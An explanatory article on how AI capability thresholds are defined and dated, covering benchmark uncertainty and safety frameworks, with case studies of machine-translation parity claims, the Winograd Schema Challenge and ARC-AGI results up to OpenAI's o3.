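# Dating AI capability thresholds after the fact, and why observers disagree that they were crossed

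## What it means for an AI system to cross a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which people say that an AI system has reached a milestone, or at which its developer has promised extra safeguards. "Translates as well as a professional" is one such level. A system crosses the threshold when it reaches that level, whether or not anyone notices at the time. A determination is a separate event, in which a company, a regulator or a group of researchers judges formally or publicly whether a system has crossed a threshold. Some arguments about when AI reached a milestone arise because some people date it by the crossing and others by the determination. Others arise because people use the same words for different levels of ability.

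Most of the systems discussed here are AI models, programs that learn their behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following hand-written rules. Nobody specifies in advance everything a model will be able to do, so developers and outside researchers find out by testing it, often on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If a threshold is described in words, someone has to define it as a threshold on some test before anyone can date when it was crossed.

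### What "as good as a professional" leaves open

Anyone who calls a translation system as good as a professional has chosen, usually without saying so, an ability to judge, a test to represent it, a passing score, and the people the system has to match.

Whether a system has crossed a threshold depends on which ability is meant. A translation can be accurate and still read stiffly. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had professional translators mark English–Russian translations by systems from 2024, and concluded that the best machines may already have overtaken human translators in accuracy while trailing them in fluency. The ability could also mean either translating ordinary text well or avoiding blunders that no professional would make. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, collected inputs that leading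 systems mistranslate, among them "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all made the nurses women in Czech, while the human translator did not. Contributors picked these examples because machines fail on them, so the collection doesn't show how often an ordinary user meets such an error. But a publisher who cannot tolerate even one such error will date the crossing later than a tourist will.

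The operationalisation is the concrete test, score and conditions that stand for the ability. Popov and colleagues showed how much depends on it by having professionals re-mark translations that judges for the Conference on Machine Translation, the field's annual competition, had already scored. The competition judges spent a median of 34 seconds on a passage and found 0.65 errors in it on average, while the professionals took 6.31 minutes and found 4.66. The sample contained seven machine systems and one human translation. The human translation came third on the competition judges' overall scores, though hardly any of the differences were statistically meaningful, and first on a weighted count of the errors they marked. With the professionals' marks, it came first on overall score, by 0.07 points out of 100, and third on errors, behind two machines.

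Some tests produce results other than a percentage score. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Uplift is how much better or faster people perform a task with an AI system than without it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a single capability score estimated from many benchmarks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has its own version, the AECI, built on other benchmarks.

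Then someone has to set the cut-off. The American Translators Association (ATA) certifies human translators, and its *Grading Procedure* is more precise about the cut-off than claims about machines often are. A passage with 17 error points passes and one with 18 fails. Two graders mark two passages, and a third grader is used if they disagree. The association describes its standard as "obvious competence with some room for growth". Improving from 18 points to 17 does not mean gaining a new skill. If the association lowered the cut-off to 12, a machine's crossing date would be later even though the machine had not changed.

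The human baseline is the measured performance of the people a system is compared with, and "a professional" can refer to people with very different levels of skill. The ATA Chronicle's *Certification Pass Rates 2004–2014* (2016) gives a pass rate of 15.45% among 5,463 candidates, so a system as good as the typical candidate would have failed. The pilot study *Can ChatGPT Translate Like a Pro?* compared ChatGPT's English–Malay work with that of a novice and a professional, either of whom could serve as the baseline. For general intelligence, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education under the same conditions as the machine. It also distinguishes a system that beats the median person from one at the 99th percentile.

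Published human baselines often omit details that readers need to choose between them. According to *HumanVQA* (2026), only 49 of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. These omissions matter for claims of human parity, such as the 2018 claim about news translation. Human parity means that a system's performance is indistinguishable from the human baseline on a given evaluation, so matching hurried amateurs is a different threshold from matching careful specialists, even though both are called human parity.

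### Five invented models and a 90% line

Suppose a benchmark has 400 sentences, each translation either passes or fails, and everyone agrees to call 90% the professional level because a panel of translators scored that. A company releases five models in one year, and the May model scores 91%. Each model's score is an estimate of how it would do on all sentences of that kind, with a standard error of roughly √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of sentences. For the May model, that is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 400), or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 88.2% to 93.8%.

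| Model | Score | 95% range | Sentences passed on all of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 84% | 80.4–87.6% | 72% |
| March | 88% | 84.8–91.2% | 78% |
| May | 91% | 88.2–93.8% | 83% |
| July | 92% | 89.3–94.7% | 86% |
| September | 95% | 92.9–97.1% | 91% |

The crossing came somewhere from March to September. The January model is clearly below the 90% line and the September model is clearly above it, while the ranges for March, May and July all contain 90%. A newspaper would date the crossing to May, the first score above 90%, but the data support only the wider interval.

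The date depends on the choice of cut-off and panel. With a cut-off of 85%, the March model is the first to pass. With 93%, it is the September model, though its range dips to 92.9%, so the pass is not quite certain. If the panel consists of specialists with no time limit who score 94%, the newspaper's date becomes September, and if it consists of untrained bilinguals who score 83%, the date becomes January. The panel's own score is uncertain too. If the original 90% has a standard error of 2.5 points, which a small panel could easily produce, the January model's six-point deficit and the September model's five-point lead both fall within the combined margin of error, so neither end of the interval can be established.

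Reliability is another requirement, though people tend to leave it unstated. Burnell and colleagues warn that one system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task, especially a complex, multi-step one. If a professional is someone who gets a sentence right every time, the last column of the table is the relevant one. Only the September model reaches 90% there, and it exceeds 90% by much less than the margin of error.

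Even the ranges are too narrow if the 400 results are not independent. They might come from 40 sentences, each translated ten times. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller (2024) for the point that standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the naive ones. If the ranges in the table were three times as wide, January's would reach up to 94.8% and September's would reach down to 88.6%.

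*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) states that a benchmark result depends on the model, the benchmark and its version, how testers prompt or equip the model, the computing budget, the judge and the date of the test. A forecast that gives a date also needs a defined target, a measure of progress and a rule for what counts as reaching the threshold.

### Contamination, elicitation, saturation and rule-out

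Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, makes a crossing look earlier than it was. If a dozen of the May model's passes were due to sentences in its training data, its true score would be 88%, not 91%.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation, by contrast, makes a score too low. Had someone let the March model revise its drafts, it might have scored 92%, which would date the crossing to March even though nobody knew it then. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single score under a single protocol cannot fully describe what a leading model can do. Where extra computing brings no improvement, the cause may be a real limit or the design of the test. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras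 and Salahshoor, 2026) cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain multi-step tasks.

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computes exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. (The paper replaces the number of test items with its square root to keep very large benchmarks from dominating.) The five invented models would give a value of 0.26, which counts as low. Five later models spread between 95% and 97% would give 0.90, and the benchmark would then be nearly useless for dating any harder threshold. Of the 60 real benchmarks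 in the study, 29 had values of 0.7 or above. A benchmark can remain unsaturated even after all the models beat the human baseline, because their scores may still differ measurably from one another.

A rule-out is a demonstration that a model is clearly below a threshold. In the invented example, only the January model can be ruled out. The March model scored under 90%, but its range extends to 91.2%, so a cautious company could not exclude that it had crossed. Rule-outs matter for safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie safeguards to capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that let the company keep its existing safeguards if it determined that a model was "sufficiently below" the relevant thresholds. The crossing in the example dates to March if failure to show this counts as a crossing,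 and to September if the rule requires proof that the model has the ability.

### Four dates for one crossing

People who agree on the test, the cut-off and the baseline can still name different dates, because they are dating different events. Suppose the company had finished training its May model the previous December and its staff had used it since. Outside linguists test it in August, and a professional association accepts their result the following February. Observers who agree on all these facts could still choose dates up to fourteen months apart: December, when a trained system first had the ability; May, when the public could first use it; August, when the linguists produced the evidence; or February, when the association made its determination.

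The order can vary. Companies with safety frameworks usually test before release and may decide then whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes evaluations before deployment, during training and afterwards. The date on which the ability first existed must nearly always be inferred, since testers see only the versions they test.

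Outsiders normally learn what a model can do around the time of its release, but a company may use the model internally well before then, or never release it. Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated May 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic provisionally used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally late in training. Stix and colleagues, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), found it unclear whether developers assess internal systems in the same way as released ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that the abilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess. Models capable of AI research may ordinarily stay internal. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence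 Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models to themselves.

Academic evidence also lags. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the models in the median paper trailed the best public model at the time of testing by 10.45 ECI points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure rests partly on estimated test dates, because only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full stated a test date. Among papers that did state a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The smaller figure is probably safer, but even with that gap, a paper reporting that "AI" cannot do something may describe a model that others had already surpassed when it was tested.

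### Who needs the date

Historians of AI need a definition of crossing a threshold to put events in order, for instance to decide whether an ability appeared before or after the training method that supposedly produced it. They also have to distinguish moving the goalposts, which means raising the requirement for a milestone after a system has met the earlier one, from showing that the earlier test never measured the ability in question. In the second case, historians should discard the older date.

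Forecasters need settled cases to learn from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of attempts to predict artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most valuable work). If nobody can date a milestone, predictions about it never resolve and can't be used to judge the forecaster's method. Better definitions would help only up to a point, since the report finds substantial disagreement even among people who share definitions and information.

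For those who must act on a safety framework, the date determines when safeguards must be in place. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. If the invented company had set such a threshold at 90% and waited for February's determination, it would have sold the May model for nine months, and used it for fourteen, without the extra safeguards. If it had instead acted the first time it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have added safeguards starting with the March model, and might have paid for ones that this model did not need.

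## Human-level translation: the 2018 parity claim and its re-examination

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft claimed that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators do. The claim is unusually easy to examine because the team defined human parity and published its translations and ratings. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between human raters' scores for machine and human translations of a test set. By August two groups of academics had repeated the comparison with other raters and a different design, and both found the human translation better.

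### What Microsoft measured

The test set came from the 2017 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) and contained 2,001 sentences of news. Microsoft drew samples from it and hired bilingual crowd workers, 15 for each round of rating. A worker saw one Chinese sentence with one English version and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The sentences came in random order, so nobody read an article from start to finish. To catch careless workers, the team included deliberately damaged translations. It also rescaled each worker's scores so that strict and lenient workers counted equally.

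Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the human translation 68.5, with more than 1,800 ratings for each. The difference was not statistically significant, so the system met the definition of parity. The same workers gave Google's public translation service 54.1 and Microsoft's own 56.0, so the new system was a large advance even if "parity" is the wrong word for it.

Microsoft could have made a stronger claim by using WMT's own human translation of these sentences, which scored only 62.1, significantly below the machine. But the team knew that this translation contained errors and ordered a new one to serve as the main human baseline. The paper also says that the result may not hold for other languages or kinds of text, and that the system still makes mistakes.

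The headline figures combine three rounds of rating on a single sample of sentences. Workers also rated three other samples, and on each the human translation scored higher on average than the best system, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. The team treated each result as a tie and did not pool them because it thought pooling might disrupt the rescaling. Still, the human translation led in all three samples, which suggests a small human advantage that no single sample was large enough to confirm.

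### News that began in English

About half of the "Chinese" test sentences were originally English news that WMT's translators had put into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into their original language. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, suspected that this made the task easier, since translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing. In samples of equal length, the ratio of distinct words to total words was 13% higher in the Chinese originals than in the translations, which supported their suspicion.

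Five people ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences, which were shown in their original order with the neighbouring sentences visible. A statistical method called TrueSkill turned the rankings into scores. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. On sentences originally written in English, Microsoft's system scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, a difference that was not significant.

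Toral and colleagues then reanalyzed Microsoft's ratings, separating the sentences originally written in Chinese from the rest. On those sentences, the human translation scored higher (p = 0.06 in a model of all the ratings, p < 0.05 in a model of those sentences alone). The statistical margin is thin, but this is probably the most damaging result for the original claim, because it uses Microsoft's raters and method and changes only which sentences count.

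The evaluators' expertise also affected the results. Two of the five were professional translators, and the other three were language-technology researchers with no training in translation. On the Chinese originals, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead, while the researchers put it 0.38 ahead, a difference that was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.25, against 0.13 for the researchers. Both figures are low, and two professionals are a very small sample.

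Some of the human translation was also poor. In the half of the text originally written in English, Toral and colleagues found the errors "Take a look of" and "Los Angles" in Microsoft's new human translation. They suspected that it was the work of an inexperienced translator or lightly corrected machine output.

### Single sentences and whole articles

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) used only articles originally written in Chinese, and their raters were all professional translators, with 13.7 years of experience on average. Each rater compared the human translation with the one from Microsoft's best system without knowing which was which, sometimes for a single sentence and sometimes for a whole article. Four raters saw the Chinese and judged accuracy, while four others saw only the English and judged fluency.

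| Question | Unit | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Raters showed no significant preference only in the first row, which is the closest to Microsoft's own test. In every other row, they significantly preferred the human translation.

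The first and second rows differ because of how much text the raters could see. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, with no access to its earlier choices. In a six-sentence article about a Chinese app, it gave the app different names, including "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone reading the whole article notices the inconsistency at once, but a rater who sees only one of those sentences finds a plausible name and scores it well. Averaging thousands of such scores doesn't help, because none of them can reflect an inconsistency between sentences.

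Raters miss errors of reference in the same way, because a pronoun often depends on an earlier sentence. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) cites an article about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter, in which the system wrote "his family" and later "their hard work". A rater who sees only the first sentence and doesn't know who Zhang is has no reason to object to "his".

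The experiment was small, with only two raters left for each sentence-level question after Läubli, Sennrich and Volk discarded sentence ratings from people who had also read the same passages in full articles. Context also cannot explain the whole result, because professionals found the human English more fluent even one sentence at a time. But a much larger evaluation gave similar results. At WMT in 2018, an English-to-Czech system significantly outscored the human translation, though the organisers warned against treating that as parity. In 2019 WMT introduced document context and used only original source texts, and the same system scored significantly below the human translation. Its deficit in average standardised score was 11–22% when raters judged sentences alone, 24% when they judged them in order, and 39% when they judged whole documents.

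### Why a tie does not show equality

Microsoft's definition has a weakness that better raters and longer texts would not fix. A significance test assumes there is no difference and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. In the first row of the table, excluding ties, the human translation got 86 votes and the machine translation 103. If raters had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time, so the result is no reason to reject that assumption.

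The 95% range for the human translation's share of the votes runs from 38% to 53%, so the result is consistent with an even split, a slight preference for the human translation or a marked preference for the machine's.

The less data there is, the easier it is to find a tie. Suppose professionals favour the human translation in 60% of the cases where they have a preference. A test with 50 votes would miss this about three times in four, and under Microsoft's definition each miss would count as parity. Microsoft's ratings contain an example. A version that people had made by correcting Google's output tied with the fresh human translation in the second and third rounds of rating, but was significantly worse when the team pooled all three rounds.

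To show equality, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference counts as negligible, then collect enough votes for the whole 95% confidence interval to fit inside that limit. If they treat any share of the votes between 45% and 55% as negligibly different from half, they need about 385 votes, even if the votes split evenly. Läubli and colleagues remarked in 2018 that "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, when the definition requires only the absence of a significant difference.

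### Rules for a fairer test

The 2020 article by Läubli and colleagues brought together members of both 2018 teams and drew five recommendations from their results:

1. Choose professional translators as raters.
2. Have them judge documents, not sentences.
3. Ask about fluency as well as accuracy.
4. Do not edit the human translation heavily for fluency.
5. Use texts originally written in the source language.

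The fourth came from a new experiment, for which the researchers bought a second human translation from another agency, which edited it heavily to make the English read well. When professionals compared whole articles for accuracy, they preferred this version to the machine's by 50% to 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The editing had removed some content. In the second human translation, 62 of 150 sampled sentences had lost some meaning, compared with 34 in the machine translation and 22 in Microsoft's human translation. On fluency, the professionals preferred the second human translation to the machine's by 61% to 18%.

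Even when professional raters judged whole articles, Microsoft's system was, by Microsoft's definition, at parity in accuracy with one agency's paid translation. The document-level argument refutes the 2018 claim only when the system is compared with the better of the two human translations.

For the same article, one author marked errors without knowing who or what had produced each version, and found at least one error in 118 of the 150 machine-translated sentences, 81 of those in Microsoft's human translation and 103 of those in the other agency's. Microsoft had earlier checked 500 of its system's sentences using nearly the same list of error types and found wrong words in 7.6% of them, compared with 57% in the later check. The samples differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Annotators vary so much in strictness that an error rate means little unless the same person has also marked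 the human translation.

### The "super-human" results of 2019

The 2019 WMT competition led to three more claims, each involving a system from Facebook. The system had apparently reached parity from English to Russian and, along with several other systems, from German to English. From English to German, it scored significantly higher than the human translation, which people called super-human performance.

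Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, saw three problems with the evaluation. Raters scored one sentence at a time, in order but without being able to look ahead. They were crowd workers and researchers, not translators. For German to English, they compared each version with a human translation used as the reference, instead of with the German original.

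Toral had eight translators and six other bilingual people compare human and machine translations side by side, with the whole source document available. The comparison covered the first 20 documents in each translation direction. From English to Russian, the translators preferred the human translation by 42% to 34%. This difference was significant, so the claim for that direction failed.

The German-to-English results show how judging against a reference translation can mislead. WMT had two human translations, and it used one as the reference and entered the other in the contest. The machine's wording was much closer to the reference than the competing human translation was, so raters may have marked the human translation down for being different. When Toral's two translators judged against the German source instead, they clearly preferred the competing human translation to both the machine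 translation and the reference. They had no significant preference between the machine translation and the reference. Whether the machine had reached parity therefore depended on which human translation it was compared with.

Only the English-to-German claim survived, and it was reduced from super-human performance to parity. Translators chose the human version in 36.9% of cases and the machine's in 34.9%. This is better evidence of equality than most results without a clear winner, because the 432 votes for one version or the other narrow the human translation's share to between 47% and 56%. But the votes came from only two translators, one of whom leaned towards the human version and the other slightly towards the machine's. Toral also suspected that the human translation was not as good as it could have been.

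Toral left open who should judge translations. Most people who use machine translation are not translators, and the one non-translator who rated German to English preferred the machine to the competing human version by 66% to 19%. If the threshold is "good enough that ordinary readers don't prefer a human", non-translators are the relevant judges, and the date moves earlier. However, people who need a translation usually can't check it against the source, as a bilingual rater can, and may be happy with a fluent sentence that is wrong.

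### When professionals count the errors

A year later, Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google (2021) tested the human lead in a different way in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They took ten versions from WMT 2020, including human translations, in each of two directions, English to German and Chinese to English. Three professional translators with access to the full document checked each segment. They highlighted every error, up to five per segment, and labelled its type and severity. A major error counted for 5 points, a minor one for 1, a small punctuation error for 0.1 and a completely garbled segment for 25.

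From English to German, the two ordinary human translations averaged 0.75 and 0.91 points per segment, and the best machine 2.02. From Chinese to English, the human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine 5.03. WMT's raters, by contrast, had scored only one human translation from Chinese to English, and they ranked it last of nine, below every machine. Their ranking for that direction was negatively correlated with the professionals' ranking, and a system from the Chinese company DiDi fell from second place in WMT's ranking to ninth in the professionals'.

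A third English-to-German version helps to explain the disagreement. Linguists produced it by rewording an existing human translation as freely as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last of the ten, while the professionals ranked it third, ahead of all the machines. Freitag and colleagues concluded that less expert raters favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the source and which machines tend to produce.

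The parity claim had held up in Toral's test of this language direction, although the texts here were new and Facebook's 2019 system was not among the entries. The result does not overturn Toral's finding about that system, but it makes it hard to believe that English-to-German machine translation in general had caught up with human translators by 2020.

### From 2024 to 2026

WMT has since adopted much of this advice. In 2024, it had professional annotators evaluate 11 language pairs by marking the faulty parts of each translation, according to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2024). The paper's subtitle includes the words "MT Is Not Solved Yet". Popov and colleagues likewise found that that year's best English-to-Russian systems still trailed human translators in fluency, if not in accuracy.

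The 2025 results favoured the machines much more. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 60 systems translated whole documents from their original language. The texts came from news, speech and social media and were picked for difficulty. Professional annotators rated translations in 15 language pairs. The human translation was in the top group, whose members the ratings could not reliably separate, in only six pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine ranked higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14 pairs.

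In 2018, each improvement to the test improved the human translators' results against the machines. By 2025, WMT had made most of those improvements and the machines were usually ahead, so most of the old objections no longer explain the result. One remaining objection is that the human translation may be weak, in which case a system could beat it and still lose to a better translator. The organisers also chose subjects that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, which leaves out medicine and law.

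Scoring the translations with software would have given yet another result. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human annotators ranked it well below the leaders.

Literary texts were the easiest kind to translate in 2025, and speech was the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. The English literary material was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the Japanese material came from two short stories in accessible prose. The organisers selected difficult passages for news, speech and social media, but had too little literary text to do the same there. The finding therefore supports a claim about straightforward narrative, but hardly any claim about poetry or a demanding novel.

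The 2025 competition added two languages with little training data, pairing English with Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, and with the Kenyan form of Maasai, both as target languages. The total of nine pairs out of 15 combines languages with such different resources that it doesn't show how well systems translate any one of them. In announcing a separate task on specialist terms, WMT (2025) described general translation as nearly human "at least for the high-resource languages", but science, finance and law as far from solved. Special test suites in the main competition also showed that systems still had trouble with non-standard input, terminology and grammatical gender.

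WMT's organisers planned to have people evaluate every system submitted in 2026 by comparing translations directly (contrastive evaluation) instead of scoring each alone (WMT, 2026). Toral and Läubli's teams had used direct comparison in their parity tests. The organisers were also considering tests of formal and informal voice and of whether a system can reproduce a writer's internet slang, abilities the 2018 claim did not cover.

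### Which parity claims hold, and from when

The evidence for parity is now strongest for general text in well-resourced languages, where professional annotators who mark errors in whole documents often rank a machine first. It is weaker for the fluency of English-to-Russian translation and for literature beyond simple narrative. Results in specialist fields and on unusual input are still evidence against a general claim of parity. Lay raters have supported parity since 2018, but professionals reversed their verdicts more often than those of other raters.

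The 2025 competition did not include Chinese to English, so it cannot show when Microsoft's original milestone was reached. It scored English to German only automatically, so it did not retest the surviving claim from 2019 either. For Chinese to English, human translations still scored clearly higher than the 2020 systems in the professional annotation.

| Defensible date | What has to count as crossing |
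|---|---|
| March 2018 | Bilingual crowd workers, rating the accuracy of single Chinese-to-English news sentences, show no significant difference between machine and human. About half the source sentences may themselves be translations. |
| August 2019 | Translators who can consult the whole document show no significant preference between one English-to-German news system and one human translation. Toral made this determination in May 2020. |
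| 2024 | Professionals who mark errors find the best English-to-Russian machines at least as accurate as a human translator, and fluency does not count. |
| November 2025 | Professional annotators rank a machine above the available human translation of general documents in most of the language pairs tested. |
| No date yet | Machines match competent specialists across languages and subjects, including technical terms, difficult literature and unusual input. |

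## General reasoning: the Winograd and ARC-AGI tests

Nobody can grade reasoning as directly as a professional translator can mark the errors on a page. Researchers testing whether a machine can reason must choose a problem that seems to require it, then decide what a correct answer proves. The Winograd Schema Challenge and the ARC-AGI puzzles are two such tests. Machines went from very low scores to scores close to people's on both, but the designers denied that the machines had the broader ability that had made the tests interesting.

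### A test made of pronouns

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A machine can get through a short conversation by joking and dodging questions, so Levesque wanted questions with one right answer. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set out the full proposal in a 2012 paper, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

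The best-known Winograd question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and asks which object is too big. English speakers answer "the trophy" without noticing that "it" could mean either object. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. A program that always picks the first object named, or the one nearest the pronoun, gets one version right and the other wrong. Because the test uses one version of each pair, chosen at random, such a program scores 50% on average. Levesque and colleagues argued that to do better, a subject has to work out that a thing fails to fit when it is too large or its container is too small. They called the questions "Google-proof" because a large collection of text would probably not help. They excluded pairs that word association could settle, such as one asking whether some women or their pills were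 pregnant.

For years the Winograd test looked as hard as its designers had hoped. At its only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a set of 60 related pronoun problems. Scores rose after the arrival of language models trained on large amounts of text. In May 2019 a team led by Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student at Oxford, reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 questions, and in November another team reached 90.1%, compared with around 95% for people.

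The 2012 proposal required human-level accuracy. With 273 questions, the 95% range around the November score is 86.6% to 93.6%, so the system fell slightly short on a strict reading, although researchers still called the test beaten.

### Why the designers denied that passing showed common sense

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had written the proposal with Levesque, later wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Kocijan and two others (Kocijan et al., 2022). They accept that machines had largely overcome the challenge as originally formulated, but deny that this showed common sense. In their view, the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was never an adequate test of commonsense reasoning.

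Some of their evidence concerns flaws in the questions. Word association is enough to answer 37 of the 273, although the rules were supposed to exclude such questions. This flaw can't account for the result, because even if the best 2019 system got all 37 right, it must have answered about 89% of the other 236 correctly.

Experiments by Elazar and colleagues in 2021 provide stronger evidence. They changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to remove unintended help, and the models' performance fell significantly. But Kocijan and colleagues note that this analysis focused on models further trained on labelled examples, and did not address more recent successes by models without that training.

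The other argument is that pronoun questions test only a small part of what people know about the world. The collection hardly touched ethics, farming or crafts such as knitting. Even when models chose the right answer, they often could not pick out the right explanation for it. People may need common sense to work out what "it" refers to, but a model trained on half a trillion words may be able to do so another way.

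The designers had offered the test as sufficient to show thinking. In 2012 they argued that a subject had to understand the situation to do better than guessing, and that using background knowledge in this way was what they informally called thinking. If they were right, the machines that passed the test in 2019 were thinking. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject the premise, and needs evidence besides the test that the machines lacked common sense. Without that evidence, concluding that the test was bad because a machine passed it is circular.

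Kocijan and colleagues explicitly give up the premise. Their independent evidence includes nonsensical answers from language models, which are relevant, but also failures of speech transcription, autocorrect and robots, which were different systems from the ones that had passed.

In February 2011, years before any machine did well on the challenge, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that it would attract clever brute-force methods that solved it without any understanding. Others made similar predictions. The email is the designers' best defence against a charge of changing the rules, because it shows that the objection at least predates the success, though they did not accept it then.

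Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test would be to ask a system to answer open questions about a long document or to carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely. Someone who adopted that standard in 2022 would now have to argue about how reliably models do these tasks, because the ability alone no longer separates machines from people.

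### Chollet's definition and a small puzzle

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, tried to deal with this problem in the definition of intelligence itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several weights, the formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

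intelligence ≈ average of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a game, one after a hundred practice matches and the other after ten million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Nobody can calculate the ratio in that definition exactly, because the underlying theory measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and no general procedure can find that length. The definition therefore serves as a guide to designing tests.

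Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. According to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Chollet designed its 1,000 puzzles by hand. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply the same rule to a new grid.

Here is an invented example on three-by-three grids. The first pair starts with a single blue square at the top left and ends with the whole top row blue. The second pair starts with a single red square in the middle of the bottom row and ends with the whole bottom row red. The rule seems to be that a coloured square spreads along its row, although a solver who had seen only the first pair might have guessed "make the top row blue". The test grid has a yellow square at the top right and a green one at the bottom left. No example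 started with two coloured squares, but most people would make the top row yellow and the bottom row green, and leave the middle row empty.

The solver needs no language or schooling, only ideas such as object, row and colour. Because the rule is new, a memorised answer doesn't help. But the score records only whether the output is right, not how many similar puzzles the system was trained on, so it measures the numerator of Chollet's ratio much better than the denominator.

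### OpenAI's o3 in December 2024

Language models made almost no progress on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That year the foundation ARC Prize, which Chollet runs with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, offered a grand prize for a score of 85%. On 5 December, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) described the test as unbeaten, with a best score of 55.5% on the private puzzles. Fifteen days later OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, which the foundation had tested at two computing budgets. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the figures.

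| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on 100 unpublished puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Estimated cost per unpublished puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The foundation later estimated the costs from the prices of a related model. People had solved the puzzles for about $5 each.

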